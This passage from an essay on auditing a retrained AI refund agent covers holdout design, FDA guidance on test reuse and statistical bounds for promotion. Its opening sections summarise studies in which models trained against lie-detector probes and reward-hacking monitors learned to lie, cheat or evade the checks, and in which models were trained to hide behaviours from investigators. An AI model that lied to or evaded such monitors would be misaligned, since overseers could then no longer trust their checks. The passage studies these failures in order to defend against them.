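In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models on answers labelled with the help of a lie detector. The detector was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Some models learned from rewards for answers they generated themselves. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, these models lied more than 85% of the time, but one trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in only 8% of its answers. A stronger penalty for departing from an honest reference model also reduced lying. Models that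 learned from fixed pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy.

If the detector catches a lie with probability p, lying scores an average of 2 − 3p points, which is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever p is above one third. So if the detector had missed lies at random, catching half of them should have been enough to make honesty score higher. The models still lied at much higher detection rates, which suggests that the detector's misses followed a pattern that training could exploit.

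In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it whenever a monitor flagged an answer. With real monitors, most runs still ended in cheating. They also simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the simulated 90% monitor, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

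The refund shop's reviewers resemble the real monitors because they miss the same hard errors month after month. Wong and colleagues also found that monitors which gave the model more to learn from were better at suppressing cheating, but that models learned to evade them more often.

A check can become less reliable even while behaviour stays good, so good behaviour alone doesn't show that the check is still reliable. Wong and colleagues built a probe from the outputs of three earlier training runs. The probe suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, its scores drifted down about as much as those of a probe that had failed to prevent cheating.

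The score on a check used in training can also look good when behaviour is bad. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a model against two related monitors, with three runs for each that differed only in their random starting conditions. At the end of training, the median suspicion score was zero in all six runs. Tests not used in training showed that the models cheated on 9% to 16% of tasks in three runs and on 88% to 94% in the other three. Six runs are too few to show which monitor is better, but they show that the same score can accompany very different behaviour.

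Updating a detector during training seems to help. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes that the researchers kept refitting as the model changed. Models trained against fixed probes soon satisfied them but remained harmful. With refitted probes, one model's score on a separate honesty test rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its general abilities did not decline. The models also gave fewer harmful answers, but partly because they often produced garbled text instead.

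The researchers then fitted new probes to the trained models, and these distinguished honest from dishonest text almost as well as probes had before training (an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99). The researchers fitted the new probes on the same labelled examples that guided the training, so this is weaker evidence than a check by an unrelated method would be. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also reports that probes refitted after training regained high accuracy. How well the original probes still detected toxicity depended on the training method.

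*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports the most favourable result. The researchers built a monitor using an early version of a programming model, which hardly ever cheated, and tested it on a later version that cheated often. Neither version had trained against the monitor. The monitor flagged every cheating answer among 553 responses and raised 14 false alarms, though ten of those involved responses that contained reasoning related to cheating. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the monitor to guide training. Cheating stayed near zero even when training lasted twice as long, and the model solved more tasks honestly than it did without the monitor.

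The outcome depends on how much the detector misses, whether its misses follow a pattern, how freely the model can explore, and whether anyone updates the detector. These experiments mostly used small models and kinds of misbehaviour that were already known to be measurable. The researchers could tell honesty from evasion only because they measured behaviour separately. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend extra held-out monitoring for anyone who trains with a lie detector, even a good one.

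### Does training on one check weaken the others?

A held-back check is less useful if training against a different check also weakens it. One commenter on the 2026 essay proposed an experiment to measure this. Researchers would train a model against one of several methods for detecting misbehaviour, then measure how much the misbehaviour declined and how much worse the other methods became at detecting what was left.

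Nobody appears to have published this experiment in full. The closest is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess when questioned. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour, with or without extra tools.

Training against confession seems to have affected other detection methods too. When models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and then received a milder form of this training, tools that examine a model's internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training was stronger, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 points. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, but those groups also differed in how they had learned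 their behaviours.

These results suggest that a developer can't assume a second check is unaffected just because nobody trained on it. They don't show whether training against one check reduces misbehaviour, because Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately kept the hidden behaviours in place.

### Audits of the refund agent

Suppose the specialist audits a fresh random sample from each new version of the refund agent, and one version fails. The engineers discard it and train another in a substantially different way, without using the audited cases. They have used the audit to select which version to keep, but not to train any version, so a later pass is about as strong evidence as MacDermott's calculation implies.

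If the engineers instead add the specialist's corrections to the training data, they are training on the check. Auditing the same cases again would measure leakage, because the agent has already seen the corrections. Fresh cases avoid that problem, but the agent may now have learned what this specialist accepts, just as it earlier learned what the reviewers accepted. The harm is small if the specialist misses very little, and the agent may improve a great deal. Training on the corrections can therefore be the right decision, as long as the shop has another check to test the result.

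Many rounds of selection can have much the same effect as training. Suppose engineers use one training method to make twenty slightly different versions. There is a 10% chance that the method is good and all twenty are fit to work alone; otherwise, none are. As in MacDermott's example, the audit passes 90% of good versions and 10% of bad ones. Even if the method is bad, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the engineers test versions until one passes, that version has only about an 11% chance of being good, compared with 50% for a version that passed on the first attempt.

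This happens even if every audit uses new cases, so it is a problem in addition to the statistical limits on reusing a holdout. If engineers read each audit report and adjust the next version to suit it, they come even closer to training on the check. An audit result is therefore hard to interpret unless the manager knows how many earlier versions failed, how similar they were, and what the engineers learned from each failure.

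## Keeping training records and evidence apart

The refund shop can protect its evidence by deciding what each case is for before anyone knows how the agent handled it. Most cases go to training. A random few form the *audit sample*, which the shop uses only for measurement.

The table lists the parts of such a design. "Established" means that regulators, researchers or companies already recommend or use the practice elsewhere. "Proposal" means that the part is an adaptation to agents' review records. Nobody appears to have tested all the parts together.

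| Part of the design | Fault it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment when a case arrives | Staff choosing which cases count | Established |
| All of a customer's cases on one side | Leakage through related cases | Established |
| A few policy clauses kept out of training | Mistaking familiar rules for general skill | Proposal |
| No audit cases in fine-tuning | Direct leakage | Established |
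| No audit cases in decision memory, prompts or synthetic data | Leakage by other routes | Proposal |
| Judges who cannot see the agent's proposal | Anchoring | Established |
| Judges who wrote no training corrections | Fitting the reviewer | Proposal |
| Planted errors | Unnoticed falls in reviewers' attention | Established |
| A permitted-use tag on every record | Accidental training on audit cases | Proposal |
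| An access log and a limit on uses per case | Adaptive reuse | Established |
| Urgent repairs that leave the old score unchanged | Errors disappearing from the result | Proposal |

### Assigning cases on arrival

When a customer's message arrives, and before the agent proposes anything, the software decides whether the request goes into the audit sample. It can combine the customer's account number with a secret key, convert the result into a random-looking number, and put the request in the sample if that number is divisible by 20. This selects about 5% of customers, and so roughly 500 of the 10,000 monthly requests. The same account always produces the same number, so three messages about one order stay together. Nobody without the key can predict whether a new customer will be in the sample.

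Cases have to be assigned to training or audit before their review results are known, because disagreements are the most useful training material. Suppose 34 of the 500 audit cases end in disagreement, for an agreement rate of 93.2%. If an engineer later moves half of the disagreements into training, 17 remain among 483 cases, and the rate rises to 96.5% even though the agent has not changed.

Reviewers handle audit cases along with all the others and don't know which cases are audits, since they might take more care with a case they knew was a test. Their decisions on audit cases are also not used for training.

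Splitting the records by customer doesn't fully separate training records from evidence. When the first complaint about a faulty batch of headphones arrives, nobody knows that thirty-nine more will follow, so complaints about that batch will probably end up in both sets. The shop should report the rate with and without these repeats.

Policy clauses need different treatment because the agent has to learn most of them. The shop can reserve a few low-risk clauses at random, such as the one on kettle warranties, and keep every case under them out of training for three months. If the agent gets 96% of ordinary audit cases right but only 88% of those under reserved clauses, the manager has a reason not to give it unfamiliar work. However, the agent learns nothing from corrections under the reserved clauses during those three months.

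The FDA asks for a stronger separation in its December 2024 guidance on AI medical devices that change after approval. It states that test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. An online shop may have only one site, so testing on different customers and clauses is a weaker substitute.

### Closing every route into the agent

Keeping audit cases out of the fine-tuning files is the obvious step. The shop also has to keep them out of:

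- decision memory, including any search index built from old cases
- the examples and rules in the agent's instructions
- the source material for synthetic training cases
- the data used to train or adjust an automatic scorer
- the notes of any coding agent that helps to improve the refund agent.

A written rule is easy to break by accident, so each record should carry a tag for its permitted use: "training", "audit", "planted" or "spent". The training software can read only records tagged "training" or "spent", and the other two kinds are kept in a separate store. Shahid and colleagues intend the structured record of a reviewer's change to be used for auditing, workflow improvement, policy adjustment and agent evaluation. The tag would let an organisation keep that common format while preventing any one record from being used for two incompatible purposes.

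Some copies are harder to control. The reply to an audit customer is also in the shop's sent mail, and an agent that can search old emails could find it. If another company hosts the model, every test sends audit cases to that company's servers, so the contract has to forbid training on those cases.

### Judges who did not write the corrections

For each audit case, a judge decides what the shop should have done. The judge sees the customer's message, the photographs, the order history and the policy, but not the agent's proposal or the reviewer's decision. Hiding the proposal keeps the judge from anchoring on it. The judge has never written training corrections, so the agent is less likely to have learned the judge's habits.

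FDA's guidance on software that helps doctors find abnormalities in medical images is a partial precedent. FDA recommends that the clinicians who establish the correct answers should not also take part in the study that measures how well clinicians perform with the software, because that would bias the results. The recommendation does not mention people who labelled training data, but the same concern about bias applies to them.

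Even judges who are not the original reviewers may skip the photographs if they learned the job from those reviewers. Their instructions should require them to open every file, and the shop should compare their answers with later events where it can. The warehouse inspects every returned jacket, so its report can confirm or contradict a customer's claim of damage. Complaints are less useful because they rarely reveal overpayments.

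Judging the agent by later information can also be unfair. If the photograph showed an undamaged jacket and the warehouse then found a torn lining, the agent's proposal was wrong, but neither the agent nor a careful person could have known. The judge can record two answers, one based on what the agent could see and one based on what the shop learned later. A manager deciding whether to replace reviewers would use the first to compare the agent with people and the second to estimate the cost of errors.

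Someone then has to decide whether the proposal matches the judge's answer. An $80 refund differs from $80 of store credit, but a goodwill payment of $12 may be as good as one of $15. The judge should write down the acceptable range in advance. Otherwise, whoever makes the comparison can widen it in the agent's favour. FDA recommends that developers of detection software set their scoring rule before the evaluation and, where it matters, show how the results change under stricter and looser versions.

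### One torn jacket on two paths

A customer returns an $80 jacket 34 days after delivery and attaches a photograph of a torn sleeve. The policy entitles the customer to a full refund because the jacket arrived damaged.

| Step | If it is a training case | If it is an audit case |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The software tags it "training" | The software tags it "audit" and hides the tag from reviewers |
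| Proposal | The agent proposes store credit | The agent proposes store credit |
| Review | The reviewer doesn't open the photograph and accepts | The reviewer doesn't open the photograph and accepts |
| Independent judgement | None | A judge opens the photograph and writes "$80 refund" |
| Outcome for the customer | Store credit | Store credit, which the shop later replaces with a refund |
| Effect on the figures | One more agreement | One agent error and one error that a reviewer missed |
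| Effect on the agent | Memory may store the accepted proposal as a good example | None |

The audit case gives the shop a correct count and the customer the right amount of money, but it doesn't teach the agent anything. The training case would have produced a useful correction if the reviewer had opened the photograph.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors test whether reviewers still notice wrong proposals, as in the seeded checks that Weber and Taneja recommend. At the refund shop, the test could work as follows:

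1. A member of staff outside the engineering team takes a closed training case with a known answer and changes the name, order number and other details.
2. That person attaches a wrong proposal in the agent's usual format.
3. The software places it in the queue among real cases.
4. If a reviewer accepts it, the software blocks the payment.
5. The software tags the record "planted" and leaves it out of both training and the agreement rate.

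The last step matters because planted errors can distort both the agreement rate and the training data. The trained agent had 186 disagreements in 10,000 cases, an agreement rate of 98.1%. Suppose 100 easy planted errors and 100 hard ones were added, and reviewers caught 90 of the easy errors and 10 of the hard ones. If the software counted all these cases, the agreement rate would fall to 97.2%. If the engineers trained on approvals, the 100 planted errors that reviewers accepted would become examples of good work.

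Planted errors can't show by themselves what share of the agent's real errors reviewers catch, because training changes which errors remain. Combined with the audit sample, they can. Among 500 audit cases, the trained agent would make about 3 easy errors and 18 hard ones. If reviewers catch 90% of planted easy errors and 10% of planted hard ones, the estimated reviewer sensitivity is

(3 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.1) / 21 = 21%.

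The shop could also count how many of the 21 audit errors the reviewers caught, which would be four or five. That simpler estimate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the combined one. The combined estimate is modestly more precise, but this depends on the planted errors being as hard to notice as real errors of the same type.

Planting is better at detecting changes in the reviewers. If they caught 90% of easy planted errors in March and 60% of similar ones in April, the agent can't have caused the drop. Luo and Gao advise remeasuring error rates after any change to the product, the mix of traffic, the guidelines or the model. The shop would therefore plant a new set of errors after each retraining or policy change.

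The test also affects what it measures. With 200 planted errors among 10,200 cases, the share of wrong proposals in the queue rises from 4.2% to 6.1%. As in the blood-cell experiment, reviewers may become more willing to report errors while errors are more common, and less willing once the shop stops planting them.

### FDA's rules for reusing test data

The most developed precedent for this kind of separation comes from radiology, in FDA guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities, such as lung nodules, for a doctor to examine. FDA issued the guidance in 2012 and reissued it with minor updates in September 2022. Its recommendations aren't legally binding.

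Medical images with a confirmed diagnosis are hard to collect, so companies want to test successive versions on the same ones. FDA warns that the software may "implicitly or explicitly become tuned to the test data" and encourages companies to collect new, independent cases. A company that wants to reuse old ones should show that doing so introduces no unreasonable bias. FDA recommends these controls:

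- Select the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- Retire images made with outdated equipment or methods.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times each case can serve in a test.
- Maintain a "firewall", so that only the assessment team can see the data and everyone else receives only summary results.
- Log who used the data, under what test conditions, and with what result.

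The FDA compares the firewall to the one around a clinical trial's data monitoring committee, which sees interim results that are hidden from the people who might change the trial. At the refund shop, the engineers would learn that a version got 94.3% of audit cases right, but not which cases it got wrong. Thresholdout enforces a similar restriction mathematically.

As the pool of judged cases grows, tuning the agent after one test raises its score on later tests less. If the shop has 3,000 judged cases and draws 500 at random for each test, two tests share about 83 cases on average. If the engineers' adjustments after one test add four points to the agent's score on those 500 cases and nothing elsewhere, the shared cases would raise the next test's score by less than 0.7 points. FDA doesn't say how small the limit on uses should be, and the right number depends on how much the engineers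 learn each time.

When the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the judges' answers to old cases about late returns no longer describe correct behaviour, so those cases should be retired from the pool.

The log should show that the training and test cases were separate and that the developers stopped changing the software before the test. It should also show how often they had used the same test cases on other versions. The FDA wants that history to include results the company never reported. A manager at the refund shop needs the same history, because a pass means less after nineteen failures on the same cases.

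FDA also asks companies to report results on reused and new cases separately. If the agent gets 291 of 300 reused cases right (97%) and 186 of 200 new ones (93%), the combined score of 95.4% hides a four-point gap. The margin of error on that gap is also about four points, so the gap suggests but doesn't prove that the agent was tuned to the reused cases. FDA acknowledges that small subsets give wide margins but still considers the direction of the difference helpful.

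Developers can also choose test cases badly. FDA accepts test sets enriched with difficult cases, as long as developers don't choose the cases based on how their own software performed on them. It suggests reporting results for both an enriched set and a set of consecutive cases. The shop could likewise collect fifty damaged items to examine a known weakness and report that result separately from the random audit.

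FDA's newer documents keep the principle but give less detail about reuse. In a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, FDA treats it as important that test data are independent of the training data and "sequestered from the model developers", and notes that leakage makes true performance uncertain. FDA has since listed the draft among guidance it plans to finalise. The guidance on devices that change after approval, reissued in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, covers software that updates automatically. The 2024 version defines test data as data that developers never show the algorithm during training.

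These rules address leakage and adaptive reuse, but they help less with the problem of an agent fitting its reviewer. A radiology company can often check its software against a biopsy, whereas the refund shop mostly relies on people's judgement.

### Feedback loops in European and Singaporean rules

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove, or at least minimise, the risk that a system's biased outputs will affect what it takes in later. Where such effects, which the Act terms *feedback loops*, remain, developers must take suitable measures against them.

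The refund agent could easily create one if the shop trained it on wrong proposals that reviewers had accepted. Blind judging would reveal the problem, but to stop it, the shop would have to keep unchecked approvals out of training.

Article 15 also requires developers to declare the accuracy of a high-risk system and the measure they used. It doesn't require them to keep separate records for training and testing, and it doesn't rule out an agreement rate as the measure. A company could therefore address the feedback loop and still publish an accuracy figure inflated by training on the test records.

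These duties probably wouldn't cover a refund agent. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. The EU has also postponed the rules, which will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

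Singapore's guidance is voluntary but deals with agents directly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends regular audits of human oversight. It advises organisations to track how often reviewers override the agent by rejecting or modifying its actions, since a low rate may mean that reviewers are approving without checking. It also advises them to track response times and look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. IMDA added the advice on override rates and response times in a revision that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies.

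These signals are easy to collect but ambiguous, because a good agent and careless reviewers both lower the override rate. Response times may not resolve the ambiguity, since people in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers without working faster. Planted errors and independent judging would help to show why the override rate is low, but IMDA does not include them in its list of oversight checks.

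Another IMDA recommendation could cause the problem that the audit sample is meant to prevent. IMDA advises organisations to feed what they learn from monitoring into both "training datasets and evaluation frameworks", but doesn't advise them to keep the two apart. An organisation could follow this advice by turning the same failed case into both a training example and a test question, or by assigning different cases to each, as the refund shop's tags would do.

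IMDA also suggests that a change in an agent's autonomy may call for a full governance review, while small changes to prompts may need only a light one. That is sensible given the risk of any single change. But testing fifty small changes on the same audit cases can make those cases less reliable as evidence for the full review, so the log has to record small tests too.

### Repairing an urgent fault

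The most serious objection to an audit sample is that it leaves known errors unfixed. The shop loses only about 34 of January's 670 corrections by withholding 5% of the cases, but the judges' findings are a much bigger loss. In January, the original agent made about 20 hard errors in every 500 cases. Careful judges would find nearly all of those in the audit sample, whereas reviewers corrected only 38 in the other 9,500 cases.

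The shop can get similar training material without using the audit. A specialist who isn't an audit judge could check another 500 randomly chosen cases from the training side and pass every correction to the engineers. The manager can also act on the audit's general findings. If judges often find damage that reviewers missed, the shop can put the photographs on the reviewers' main screen. Reviewers would then write better corrections without the engineers seeing any audit cases.

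Some faults can't wait for that. Suppose a judge finds that the agent sent a refund to a bank account named in the customer's message instead of the card that paid for the order. A thief could exploit this the same day. The shop should stop such payments at once and then repair the agent in this order:

1. The person in charge of the audit confirms that the fault meets criteria that the shop wrote in advance, such as paying the wrong person or breaking the law.
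2. The case stays in the score of the version that made the error.
3. The software changes the tag from "audit" to "spent", and the engineers receive the case.
4. The engineers repair the agent and freeze the new version.
5. The shop tests the new version on audit cases that arrived after the engineers saw the spent one.

The old score must stay unchanged. If the trained agent makes 21 errors in 500 audit cases, its error rate is 4.2%. If the shop deleted the five most urgent errors because of their severity, 16 errors would remain in 495 cases, and the rate would appear to be 3.2%.

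The shop should draw replacement cases at random from new arrivals. If it replaced each spent case with a similar one, the sample would slowly fill with cases of faults that the engineers had already repaired. New cases will include bank-account requests about as often as customers send them, so they also fairly test whether the repair works more widely.

Engineers under pressure could overuse this exception, because they have a reason to call every fault urgent. If they receive all the judges' findings, they are training the agent on the audit. The shop can guard against this by reporting the number of spent cases with every result. Two spent cases in a quarter are unlikely to matter. If most of the errors the judges found are spent, the next audit needs new judges as well as new cases.

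### Cost and small deployments

Independent judging is slower than ordinary review because the judge starts with a blank form. If a judge needs six minutes per case, auditing 500 cases a month takes 50 hours. Ordinary review of 10,000 proposals, at one minute each, takes about 167 hours. The audit therefore adds nearly a third to review time before promotion. If the shop then drops ordinary review but keeps the audit, it spends about 117 fewer hours a month than it would on ordinary review alone. It should keep the audit, because the audit would then be its only regular source of evidence about errors.

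Whether the audit is worth paying for depends on how much harm an error could do. An organisation could reasonably accept weaker evidence for an agent that sorts internal emails, but probably should not for one that moves money. If it can't afford to audit an agent that moves money, it can keep human reviewers checking that agent's work.

A small shop has too few cases for a 5% sample to be reliable. With 200 requests a month, it would audit ten. An agent that is wrong 4.2% of the time would have about a 65% chance of making no errors in those ten, so a perfect score would be weak evidence of accuracy.

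Such a shop could use each case first as evidence and then for training. It freezes the agent and its memory for a month, and a judge decides all 200 cases. After recording the result, the shop gives the reviewers' corrections to the engineers for the next version. The cases were new when the shop tested the agent on them, so their answers couldn't have leaked into that version. The shop withholds the judge's own answers from the engineers, because training on them would teach the agent to satisfy the judge. The drawbacks are that the agent can't learn during the month, that returning customers appear in both the training and test cases, and that 200 judgements take 20 hours.

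Another option is to borrow from FDA's controls by building up a pool of judged cases over a year, drawing from it at random and limiting how often each case is used. The shop could also give up on full autonomy and promote the agent only for refunds too small for an undetected error to matter much.

### Who should hold the audit sample

Whoever controls the audit sample can weaken it by showing the engineers a few failures, dropping an awkward case or retesting until the result improves. Even honest engineers are a poor choice to control it, because once they know the failures, they can't easily ignore them while improving the agent. A manager who wants to save money on review and the company that sells the agent are also poor choices.

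FDA's guidance places the data with an assessment team inside the company but outside development. At the refund shop, that could be someone in finance or internal audit who reports to neither the engineers nor the manager responsible for refunds. This *custodian* holds the secret key and the judges' answers, runs each frozen version, returns one overall result and keeps the log. The custodian needs the authority to refuse a request for the failed cases, but doesn't need to understand machine learning.

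An outside evaluator would have less reason to please the shop's management. This matters most when outsiders such as an insurer or a business customer rely on the result. NIST's tests of volunteered AI models on blind data follow the same principle on a larger scale. But an outside evaluator may not know the shop's policies, and one who hopes for another contract has an incentive to be lenient. The contract could reduce that incentive by fixing the fee in advance and requiring the evaluator to report every test, including failures.

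Customer records may also be too sensitive to send elsewhere, in which case they can stay on the shop's servers while the outsider holds the selection key and a copy of the access log. Each month the outsider recalculates which customers belonged in the audit sample and checks that all their cases appear in the result. This would expose missing cases and unreported use of the logged data, but not wrong judgements, so the outsider should also re-judge a few cases on the shop's premises.

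For a low-risk refund agent, an internal custodian and an occasional outside check are probably enough. The case for a fully external custodian is stronger when an undetected error could do more harm, and when more people inside the organisation would benefit from the agent passing.

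## How much evidence a promotion needs after retraining

If the custodian of the refund shop's audit sample tests a retrained agent and the judges find no errors, the strength of this evidence depends on how many cases they judged, how many of the agent's errors they would have noticed, and how many earlier versions took the same kind of test.

### When an audit finds no errors

If an agent is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that a random, independent sample of n audit cases contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, this chance drops below 5% at 299 cases. A shop that finds no errors in 299 cases can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 cases without an error.

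*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons. After n operations without a particular complication, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. After 100 operations without the complication, the risk may still be as high as 3%.

These figures assume that the person checking catches every error. If that person catches only a share s, each case reveals an error with probability s × p, and the number of clean cases needed comes from

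(1 − sp)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sp).

The table applies this to careful judges and to the shop's ordinary reviewers, who caught 58% of the agent's errors before it trained on their corrections and 21% afterwards.

| Share of errors caught | Clean cases needed to support a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 58% | about 515 | about 5,160 |
| 21% | about 1,425 | about 14,260 |

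If reviewers who catch 21% of errors find none in 299 cases, the result is only evidence that the true error rate is below 4.7%. The retrained refund agent, which is wrong 4.2% of the time, would have about a 7% chance of getting this result.

The shop's audit estimated the sensitivity at 21%, with a margin of 13 points, so it could be as low as 8%. In that case, a 1% claim would require about 3,740 clean cases. Confidence in the claim would also be somewhat below 95%, because either the sensitivity estimate or the audit result could be misleading.

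Most audits find some errors. If an audit of 500 cases finds four, the upper 95% bound on the true error rate is 1.8%, which is below the 2% limit. If it finds five, the bound is 2.1%, and the agent fails. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test only 44% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.5% would pass 89% of the time. The shop needs either a larger sample or an agent with an error rate well below the limit. The retrained agent would make about 21 errors in 500 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 6%.

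### Rare errors that do great harm

To support a claim that the agent sends fewer than one refund in 10,000 to a thief's account, judges would have to review about 30,000 cases, three months of the shop's entire volume, and find no such payment. After 2,995 clean cases, the agent could still be making almost ten of these errors a month. A random sample also contains only requests that customers have sent, so it is weak evidence about a fraud that nobody has tried yet.

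For these errors, the shop needs limits that the agent can't override, and tests of those limits. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sorts an agent's actions into four classes, from those with no outside effect to those that nobody can reverse, and requires a person's approval from a specified class upward. It checks the agent's whole sequence of actions against its permissions, because a correct final answer can follow an unauthorised step. It credits human oversight only if someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. If the reviewer can't block or reverse an action, the framework treats the claim of oversight as refuted.

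At the refund shop, the payment software could refuse any refund above $100 or to an account other than the original card. Staff would then test this by attempting forbidden payments, including when part of the system is down. R-BED also assumes that two safeguards may fail together unless a test with both weakened shows otherwise. The shop should therefore not count the card rule and the reviewer as independent protections if both rely on the same order record.

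### Passing by luck

Suppose reviewers correct 5% of an agent's proposals, and the organization promotes the agent after any window of 100 cases with at most two corrections. The agent has about a 12% chance of passing any one window. Even if it never improves, its chance of passing at least once in twelve independent windows is 1 − (1 − 0.118)¹², or about 78%.

Testing each retrained version on fresh data does not prevent an unacceptable version from passing by chance. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* that the chance of at least one passing approaches certainty as the number of unacceptable versions grows.

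The promotion rule that Weber and Taneja propose for the Digital Apprentice has this problem, because the agent gets another chance to pass in every window. The rule also requires a lower correction rate than three windows earlier, but for an agent whose underlying correction rate stays at 5%, this reduces the chance of passing a 100-case window only from 12% to 11%. A person must also authorise the promotion, but that person needs to know how many windows the agent failed.

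Larger windows help a great deal. In a month of 10,000 reviewed cases, an agent with a true correction rate of 5% would almost never show a rate as low as 2%. Smaller audits can still pass borderline agents. If the shop allows up to ten errors in 500 audit cases, an agent with a true error rate of 2.5% has about a 29% chance of passing a single audit and about a 98% chance of passing at least one of twelve monthly audits.

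### Sharing an error allowance

The simplest remedy is for the shop to decide, before it sees any results, how many checks it will run, how many cases each will use, what counts as a pass and what follows a failure. If the shop accepts a 5% chance of ever promoting an agent whose true correction rate is 5%, and it plans twelve checks, it can give each check an equal share of that chance, about 0.42%.

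A 100-case window is too small to justify a promotion after retraining. An agent that needs corrections in 5% of cases has a 0.59% chance of needing none in 100. A limit of two corrections in 200 cases would work, because the same agent would pass only 0.23% of the time. An agent with a true correction rate of 1% would pass each check about 68% of the time.

If the shop doesn't know how many versions it will test, it can use a shrinking allowance. Sun and colleagues set aside a small part of the total risk for their reference analysis and divide the rest, δ, so that check number r gets

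δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²).

These shares never add up to more than δ, however many checks there are, because the sum of 1/r² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6. With a 5% allowance, the first version audited would need 348 clean cases to support an error rate below 1%, and the twelfth would need 843. An equal split over twelve checks would require 546 clean cases each time. The shrinking shares require less evidence from early versions than an equal split would, and they always leave some allowance for another check.

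Sun and colleagues tested this method on two data-analysis AI systems, one for deciding whether two drug products are equivalent and the other whether to launch a feature in a shopping app. In each of twenty runs, a language model proposed ten successive updates. The program froze each proposed version and tested it on newly simulated data in which the right answer was "not equivalent" or "no improvement". The target rate for wrong approvals was 5%. The evolving systems' rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without this validation, but at most 4.5% and 4.4% with it. The validated systems kept 82% and 96% of the best valid updates' ability to detect real effects.

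The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. The researchers could also simulate as many new cases as they wanted, each with a known answer, whereas the refund shop has to pay a judge for each new case.

### Watching results as they arrive

A manager may want to look at the audit every day and stop as soon as the result is clear. Ordinary confidence bounds don't allow this, because each is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate.

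One way to build such bounds uses a running score, which works as follows for a limit of 2% errors:

1. The score starts at 1. It compares two possibilities, that the agent is wrong in 2% of cases or in 0.5%.
2. After a correct proposal, the custodian multiplies the score by 0.995 / 0.98, or about 1.0153, because correct proposals are slightly more likely from the better agent.
3. After an error, the custodian multiplies it by 0.005 / 0.02, or one quarter.
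4. If the score reaches 20, the shop concludes that the error rate is below 2%.

If the agent's true error rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1, and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. The score therefore does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, described in the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), then caps the chance of the score ever reaching 20 at 1/20, or 5%, however often the manager checks it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that the actual chance may be well below this limit.

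With no errors, the score reaches 20 after 198 cases. A single test planned in advance would need 149, so being able to check the score at any time requires 49 more. If the agent instead gets the first 119 cases right and the 120th wrong, the score climbs to 6.1, drops to 1.5 and, with no more errors, reaches 20 at case 290. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% needs about 370 cases on average, and one with a rate of 1% needs about 2,500.

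To get a running upper bound, the custodian repeats the calculation for other limits, comparing each with an error rate a quarter as high. The bound is the lowest limit whose score has reached 20. After 500 cases with two errors, it is about 1.5%, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary bound that the shop calculates only once.

The score protects against repeated looks, but only for one frozen version. If the shop resets the score to 1 for each new version and keeps the target at 20, the chance that at least one of twelve bad versions passes could be as high as 46%. The target therefore has to rise with each version, and under the shrinking schedule it would be 33 for the first and 132 for the second.

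A shop that can't collect enough cases for any of these tests could promote the agent for only some decisions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops methods for choosing which of an AI system's decisions an expert should review. Their error guarantees do not assume that all cases come independently from one unchanging source. At the refund shop, though, the experts would have to be able to catch the hard errors.

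### Reusing a test set and recycling the allowance

Fresh audit cases are expensive, so the shop may want to test several versions on the same ones. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, designed a method for medical software, where test data are often scarce. Four of the six authors worked at FDA, though the paper does not represent the agency's official views. The method limits the chance of ever approving an unacceptable modification:

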